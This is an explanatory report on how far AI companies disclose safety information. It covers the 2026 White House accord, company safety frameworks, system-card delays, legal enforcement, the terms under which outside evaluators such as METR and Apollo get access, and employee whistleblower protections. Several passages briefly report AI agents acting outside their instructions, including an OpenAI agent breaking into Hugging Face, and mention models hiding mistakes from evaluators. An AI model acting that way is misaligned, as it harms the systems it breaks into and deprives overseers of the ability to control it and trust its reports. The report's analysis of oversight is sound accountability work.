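The most recent promise concerns audits more than publication. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI) with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Under the accord's four layers of controls, each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee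 the process (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories declared that the audits would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Without the reports, customers would have to base that confidence on knowing that an audit had taken place.

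The accord itself had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Not promised |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Not promised |
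| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Not promised |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Not promised |

A company could meet every deadline and publish only a timetable, because the auditors have no deadline to finish and holding the board meeting is only a goal.

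The accord also does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it was checking, or limit the audit to a small part of the risk. Desai wants audit reports to state what the auditor examined, what it left out and what it found. Desai's company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

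Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories did accept that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The government has also kept part of its arrangement with AI companies private. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework under which officials review leading models. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework, which it described as a confidential process. The groups behind the letter asked only for the rules of the review, not for its results.

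### What companies promise in their own frameworks

Companies usually make more precise promises in their own frameworks than in agreements with governments. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%. Firm wording such as "we will" earned more than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One of two researchers gave the first score on each criterion, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

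The overall scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Several companies did better on one group of criteria, which covered promises to share the results of evaluations:

| Company | Score | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77% | Summaries for the public and staff; reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust; notice to a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than a set level |
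| OpenAI | 64% | Public information relevant to the release decision, "for major deployments"; summaries for employees who ask |
| Microsoft | 64% | Public information about a model's abilities and limits, with care to avoid information hazards |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | An aim to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical level of ability and posed a material risk to public safety |

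Google DeepMind publishes some evaluation results in its system cards, but its framework did not commit it to publishing any. OpenAI lost marks for not promising to alert anyone if a model reached the most dangerous level of ability. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference.

These scores measure only written commitments, so a company could score 100% by promising everything and publishing nothing, and would score zero if it published every result without having promised to. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they could not judge whether the promised procedures were any good. Scoring commitments still makes sense for a study of accountability, since outsiders can't hold a company to a practice it never announced.

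The results have other limits. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026 with one that promises regular public risk reports.

### What companies actually disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) comes closer to measuring what companies do. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each one on which the company disclosed enough information. The indicators cover the whole life of a model, including its training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use it.

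The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is out of 100, was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025.

Part of the drop in the average comes from changes in how the index was compiled. In 2025 the researchers introduced new indicators, some of them harder to satisfy, and added companies that had never taken part. Nine companies appear in both editions. All nine prepared their own reports for the index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. The researchers prepared the reports on the other two, Anthropic and Mistral, which therefore lost the chance to disclose new information by taking part.

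When the researchers compared the same companies on the same indicators, they found both improvements and reversals. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Its use of Azure was already public, so OpenAI probably didn't leave it out to protect a trade secret.

Most of the index's indicators concern subjects other than safety tests, so it can't show whether companies kept their promises about those tests. It does suggest that a firm promise in one area is a poor guide to how open a company is overall. OpenAI's framework scored well above Google DeepMind's for sharing evaluation results, but OpenAI scored slightly lower than Google on the index.

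### Late and missing system cards

The clearest test of a company's promise to publish is whether it releases the system card with the model. In three well-known cases from 2025, companies gave explanations for a late or missing card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card. A Google executive said that the release was "experimental" and that the card would come when the model was generally available. People could already use the model, so the label did not reduce their exposure to any fault in it. Google published a card 22 days after the release. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments call for transparency but give no date, so the text supports both readings.

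OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model". That was consistent with the 2023 White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the existing best. But a reader who doubted OpenAI's judgment that the model added no serious danger would want to see the test results, which normally appear in a system card. In May, OpenAI opened a web page of safety scores and said it would update the page periodically.

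xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, its framework had promised to share evaluation results. A safety adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but did not give the results. In August, xAI published a card and replaced its draft framework with a final version. The final version left out specific thresholds from the draft that Grok 4 had exceeded on hacking tests.

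These cases became known because critics noticed them, so they can't show how often companies publish late. They also show that a promise to publish depends on how its terms are defined. Google relied on the meaning of "release", and OpenAI on the meaning of "frontier model". California's law now settles part of what counts as a release for the large developers and models it covers. Its definition of deployment includes most public releases, so calling a release experimental would probably not delay the report.

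### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A company can face legal consequences for breaking a voluntary promise. In the US, these come mainly from consumer law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

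Privacy policies became enforceable this way. No general federal law required American websites to have one, but once companies published them, the FTC could treat a broken privacy promise as deception. It accused Facebook of breaking several and secured a formal order against the company in 2012. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC concluded that it had violated the order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek fines if the company violates an order.

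Suppose an AI company's website says it publishes the results of its biological weapons tests with every major model. The company then releases a model, withholds a bad result and leaves the statement in place. The FTC could argue that the statement is false. The company might answer that the statement didn't affect customers' decisions, because people who buy a coding assistant don't choose it for its biological weapons tests. That defence would be weaker if its sales staff had used the safety policy to persuade hospitals or banks to buy.

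The FTC may not be eager to bring such a case. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* called for a review of the agency's earlier investigations and orders to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, and a change of administration could revive federal interest in promises companies are making now.

The same false statement could also be securities fraud if it misled investors, unless it was too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

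California's SB 53 allows more direct enforcement, since the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, whether or not a customer or investor relied on it. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, and the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex centered on that kind of ambiguity.

Only California's Attorney General can seek those fines, but private plaintiffs are already citing the law in other claims. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California computer crime law and rely on the transparency act to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the AI acted autonomously.

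### Why companies may promise less

Once a company can be fined or sued for breaking a promise, it has a reason to weaken that promise. Suppose a developer releases ten models and major updates a year and has a 90% chance of finishing each report on time. If its framework promises a full report on the day of release, it has a 65% chance of breaking that promise at least once in the year. If the framework says instead that the company "aims to publish soon after release", the company could publish every report after release day and probably still comply.

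A large developer could afford the fines alone. The company in this example averages one late report a year, which would cost it at most $1 million under SB 53. A finding that it had broken its safety policy could cost much more if customers left or other plaintiffs used the finding in their own lawsuits. The firmer promise may also bring in few extra sales.

A dispute over Nike's factories shows that this kind of pressure can reduce disclosure. In the 1990s, critics accused the company of using suppliers that mistreated workers, and Nike defended itself in press releases and letters. A Californian activist sued, claiming some of these statements were false. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that the state's laws against false advertising could apply to the statements. Nike responded by withholding its corporate responsibility report for that year. It settled the case in 2003 for $1.5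 million, before any court had decided whether the statements were false.

Nike later returned to reporting and in 2005 published a list of its suppliers' factories. By then, California's voters had made such lawsuits harder to bring by requiring private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The case is good evidence that a company may say less publicly when its statements become a legal risk, but Nike also had an interest in making the ruling look harmful while it tried to overturn it.

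AI companies have weakened some of their written promises too. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that promise and said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its framework, and later replaced them with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". It had also said it would update its safety arguments, and later said only that it might do so if necessary.

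Fear of liability might explain these changes, but there is little evidence that it does. Both companies made them before California's governor signed SB 53, although they could have anticipated the law. A company may also have found its first promise impractical, or have kept the practice and dropped only the description. Neither company gave a clear justification, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. By contrast, when Anthropic made a larger retreat in February 2026, abandoning its commitment to pause development unilaterally, it published a long explanation that critics could examine and dispute.

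Companies can also keep their voluntary promises in a separate document from the ones the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Stelling and colleagues considered the *Responsible Scaling Policy* more comprehensive. OpenAI also has one framework for legal requirements and another that goes further. If California can penalise a developer only for departing from the document it files as its legal framework, the broader promises in the other document may not be enforceable under SB 53. Consumer and securities law would still apply to them. Separating the documents could encourage companies to promise more, since they could experiment in the voluntary one without risking a fine each time they revise a practice.

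A legislature can reduce the penalty for candour by specifying what every developer must publish, so that a company gains nothing by promising less. Outside auditors can also reduce it by checking what a company does, which Stelling and colleagues suggest could hold the company to account even without firm public promises. The auditors hired under the White House Accord could do this for the six companies that signed it, but the public would benefit directly only if the companies let them publish their findings.

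## What can outside evaluators and employees see, and what may they say?

Outside evaluators and company staff both learn things about AI models that the public doesn't know. What evaluators may repeat depends almost entirely on their contract with the company. Employees sign restrictive contracts too, but some laws let them report certain dangers and offences anyway, usually to a government and rarely to a journalist.

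### From contract to published report

An AI company may require outside evaluators to sign a confidentiality agreement before they test a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from such agreements. They required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and treated the evaluators' own results as OpenAI's confidential information. The terms of the agreements were also confidential, so an evaluator might have needed permission to tell readers what it had agreed to leave out. One excerpt, however, allowed researchers to publish noncommercial work on publicly available models without approval, and ended most duties of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

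The company and the evaluators also agree on what the evaluators can see. Evaluators who can only send the model questions can count how often it hides a mistake, for example. To learn why, they may need to see its raw reasoning and training data and talk to the people who trained it.

A company that shares this material has to trust the evaluators to protect it. METR sorts what it knows into six confidentiality levels, from public information to information only certain staff may see (METR, 2026). Thieves can still target evaluators. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

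After testing, evaluators send the company a private report. The company's staff check it for factual errors and confidential details, and may start fixing the faults the evaluators found. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time for repairs before its assessors publish. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but is harder to defend for a finding that the company's safety argument was weak.

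The company may then ask for redactions. Evaluators can best judge what the public will miss when they have seen both the redacted and unredacted text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both versions of the report in draft. At the end, the evaluators publish whatever the agreement allows, and the company may include a summary in its system card.

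### METR's pilot with four companies

METR worked under looser rules than usual when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could use, but had no right to approve the joint public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

METR also wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and explained why. Its most serious concession let any company withdraw silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined, received an alarming private report and left, the public would have seen the same list of four participants. As in Dye's model, outsiders could not have told the company with the bad result from one that never took the test.

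Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several interesting details that supported the main claims, and the report doesn't mark where. METR set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies.

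The same concern affected what METR chose to write. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that weren't solidly defensible or particularly relevant, as many careful researchers would anyway. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably hurt readers more, since a customer or regulator may well want to know which company has the weakest safeguards. METR stands by its conclusions, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must share with evaluators and the public.

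### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed the terms

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. By then several AI agents had acted outside their instructions, and OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

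The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's researchers have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

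The category for privileged material could be broader than it appears. If a company asks its lawyers to investigate an accident, the lawyers' account may be privileged, and METR might have to leave it out even though it concerns safety.

A review published after new terms are announced may still follow the old ones. Anthropic could still veto the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October, because it had engaged them before the announcement. For a review published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. Readers therefore need to check the terms of each review, even when the same evaluator reviews the same company.

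OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory), and the research companies Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each has a defined task. METR's is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them.

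Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to review selected tests of model behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. California's law also leaves those models largely out of public view.

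| Agreement | Can the company stop publication? | What can it remove? | May the evaluator tell readers about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Yes, in most cases, by refusing written approval | Any confidential information | Probably only with OpenAI's permission |
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | No, but it could withdraw silently at first | Any non-public information about itself | Yes; METR did so only if the material was highly relevant |
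| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | No | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Yes, and whether they were justified |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | No, but findings from staff conversations need confirmation | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Yes, for results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

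The agreements also differ on timing. The companies in METR's pilot had a week's notice and no right to extend it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods", during which OpenAI can ask an assessor to wait.

### What "employee-like access" leaves out

Critics replied that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-level".

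Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This rule could deter employees who are worried about a project, because they may not want the company to know about the conversation.

Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from such conversations. If an engineer mentions over lunch that the team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from test records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule helps keep gossip out of the report, since the engineer could be wrong. But when the only evidence is what employees remember, OpenAI can also keep a fact out by refusing to confirm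 it.

OpenAI responds that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. MPR News reports that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

The dispute grew in early December. Apollo had planned to spend four months examining OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use, but Alex Meinke, its head of research, then complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

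The public heard about the disagreement over the scope while the work was still going on. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Under a contract like those OpenAI described in 2025, which made their own terms confidential, Apollo might have had to keep its complaint private.

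### What employees agree not to say

Almost every technology company makes its staff sign a confidentiality agreement, which protects trade secrets and other internal information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which also forbade them to reveal that the agreements existed. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

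Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he hadn't known about the threat. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from them and let Kokotajlo keep his shares. Anthropic admitted in July that it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

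A company can keep someone quiet by threatening their savings, even if it never carries out the threat. OpenAI's agreements with former employees were also secret, so nobody outside the company could have known how many were staying quiet.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. About half signed anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the signatories asked companies not to punish staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because they mostly cover illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many AI risks.

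Companies exert a milder control over current employees by reviewing their research before publication. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024 partly because the limits on what he could publish had become too tight, according to Fortune (2024). He accepted that a company needed some limits.

### Which laws override these agreements?

Four sets of rules protect some disclosures whatever the employee has signed. Only the European one clearly covers disclosures to the press.

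| Rule | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Does it protect disclosure to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations | The SEC | No |
| Trade secret immunity, US | Any individual | Suspected violations of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | No |
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | The Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can act | No |
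| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | The employer or an authority | Yes, under certain conditions |

Suppose an engineer on a safety team learns that a model gave dangerous help in a biological weapons test, and that the company omitted the result from the release report it published under SB 53. The engineer's contract forbids mentioning internal tests.

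Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule would help the engineer if the omission had also misled investors. The SEC can penalise a company for the wording of its contracts alone. In 2015 it fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 over a confidentiality form that threatened employees with discipline, although it knew of no employee who had kept quiet because of the form. The rule also applies to private companies. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, but the SEC doesn't appear to have announced a case.

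The Defend Trade Secrets Act would let the engineer give the test results to a government official or a lawyer in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The company couldn't sue the engineer for theft of trade secrets, but the act doesn't expressly rule out a claim for breach of contract. The act also wouldn't protect the engineer for reporting a danger if no violation of law was suspected.

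SB 53 fills part of that gap. The engineer could tell California's Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company had broken no law. If the report contributed to a decision to fire the engineer, the company would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must give them monthly updates on the company's response.

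SB 53 protects only employees who are responsible for assessing or managing such risks, so a programmer on the product team who came across the same test result would probably not qualify. Other California laws cover more employees, but mainly protect them when they report violations of the law.

None of these American rules would protect the engineer for calling a reporter. Boeing fired two auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. They relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of listed companies who report fraud, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2011. The court held that the act protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, but not to the press. Federal labour law lets many employees talk to reporters about their own pay and working conditions, but it usually doesn't cover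 talking about a model's danger to the public.

An engineer in a company's European office would have more options. The EU directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. If the authority took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, the engineer could go to the press. They could go to the press immediately if they had good reason to believe the breach posed an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that an authority might conceal it. No contract can remove these rights. But the directive covers only breaches of law, so an engineer who thought a lawful release was reckless would still have no protection.

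### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust.

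The researchers disputed this in a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI models, and the letter says he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing documents. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests".

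Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a rule about sensitive information while trying to make a model safer. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which information the researchers mishandled. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to judge whether the company applied its rules fairly. But if the messages were sensitive, OpenAI has a reason not to publish them.

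The American whistleblower rules would give little protection to an employee who talks to METR, because they cover reports to authorities and, in some cases, to colleagues, and METR is a private nonprofit. The employee therefore depends on the company's permission, and may not know exactly what that permission covers. A clear list of approved employees, like the one OpenAI now uses with Apollo, could protect staff from accusations of leaking, but it also lets the company choose whom the evaluator hears from.

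The three researchers warned that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said that the alleged leak was a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a sensitive detail. OpenAI disputed parts of his account. Two such cases can't show how many employees have stayed silent, but a cautious employee may see little benefit in testing what the company allows them to say.

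### How far can a reader trust an evaluator?

A reader who can't see the evidence has to judge how likely the evaluator was to find a serious problem and report it. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious fault. Suppose also that an evaluator with full access would miss or omit such a fault 20% of the time, and would wrongly report a fault in 5% of sound models. If this evaluator reports no serious fault, the reader should lower the estimate to about 8%. If narrow access meant that the evaluator missed or omitted 60% of serious faults, the same report should lower the estimate only to about 21%.

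Nobody knows the real error rates, so the terms of access are an important clue. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make them easier to compare with other evaluators'. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

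An evaluator's willingness to criticise a company is another clue. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI models doing research on their own. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. Readers can follow much of that criticism because METR gave its reasons. They have to take more on trust when an evaluator's conclusion depends on redacted evidence.

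Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges believes the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

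Money may be a smaller problem for METR than access to models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it relies on AI companies for access to their models and an allowance for using them. A donor can't easily replace access to an unreleased model, so METR would have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies even if it never took their money.

Financial auditors have a similar weakness, since the company they check also pays them, but the law compensates for it. American auditors can't own shares in a client, and a public body inspects the work of those who audit listed companies. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the board fails to deal with it, the SEC must be told. Investors can also sue auditors over accounts they certified in a prospectus.

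Unlike the companies in METR's pilot, a listed company's auditor can't leave silently. The company must file a Form 8-K that describes any important disagreements from the previous two years, and the auditor must say whether it agrees with the company's account.

The auditor Arthur Andersen approved misleading accounts for the energy company Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a body in 2002 to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. These rules have not ended accounting fraud, but they give investors reasons other than the auditor's character to trust an audit. Evaluators of AI models have no comparable rules yet, and METR said in its early years that it didn't claim to audit anyone.

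Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the largest banks. Those supervisors work for the government and can demand any record, question staff under oath and start proceedings that force a bank to change its practices. But METR can only look at what Anthropic agreed to show it and make recommendations.

METR can publish findings, unlike American bank examiners, whose findings about a particular bank are confidential. The bank itself may not reveal them either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve examiners had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. Depositors and investors learned of them only after the collapse.

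## How much larger is a company's private record than its public one?

Nobody outside an AI company can count its unpublished documents, and a count would be a poor guide to what the public is missing. Suppose a company gives a model 500 tasks, runs each one ten times and saves a 20-page transcript of every run. That produces 100,000 pages about one test, from which the company may publish a single score. Readers miss little by not seeing the transcripts unless something in them seriously undermines the score, such as a page showing that the model had seen the answers in advance.

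A company's private record can differ from its public one in four ways that are worth measuring separately. Volume is the number of documents or pages that stay private. Missing evidence is the share of what an informed person would rely on that the public version leaves out. The difference in conclusions is how far apart two careful readers would end up if one saw only the public record and the other saw everything. Delay is the time between the company learning something and the public learning it. Volume doesn't determine the difference in conclusions, since a single missing page can greatly change a reader's view while a huge private archive may not change it at all.

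### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about an AI company comes from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

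METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

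With a range that wide, the rest of the evidence matters a good deal, and most of it is missing. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Combining Bot Mutiny's summary of that table with METR's published findings gives this picture:

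| Subject | What METR could tell readers | What METR saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Growth in combined benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes | Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Obstacles | METR found no clear bottleneck for the next year | Details of possible bottlenecks |
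| Future models | Anthropic had shared forecasts for one | Details of the forecasts |

Algorithmic progress means getting a better model from the same amount of computing power. A reader trying to learn why Anthropic was moving faster would want the figures in the right-hand column.

The word "majority" is only a rough measure of the missing share. METR decided which evidence was most informative and published no percentage, so the share could be 55% or 95%. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. An outsider who read the full file might therefore reach the same uncertain estimate, with better reasons for it.

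Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, repeated this argument in public and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. This explanation fits what was redacted. A competitor could use estimates of algorithmic progress to learn how much Anthropic had gained from better methods, and a list of bottlenecks to decide where to put its own researchers. But evidence about why research is speeding up would nearly always help a competitor speed up its own, so Anthropic's reason could justify withholding almost anything that would let an outsider check the finding.

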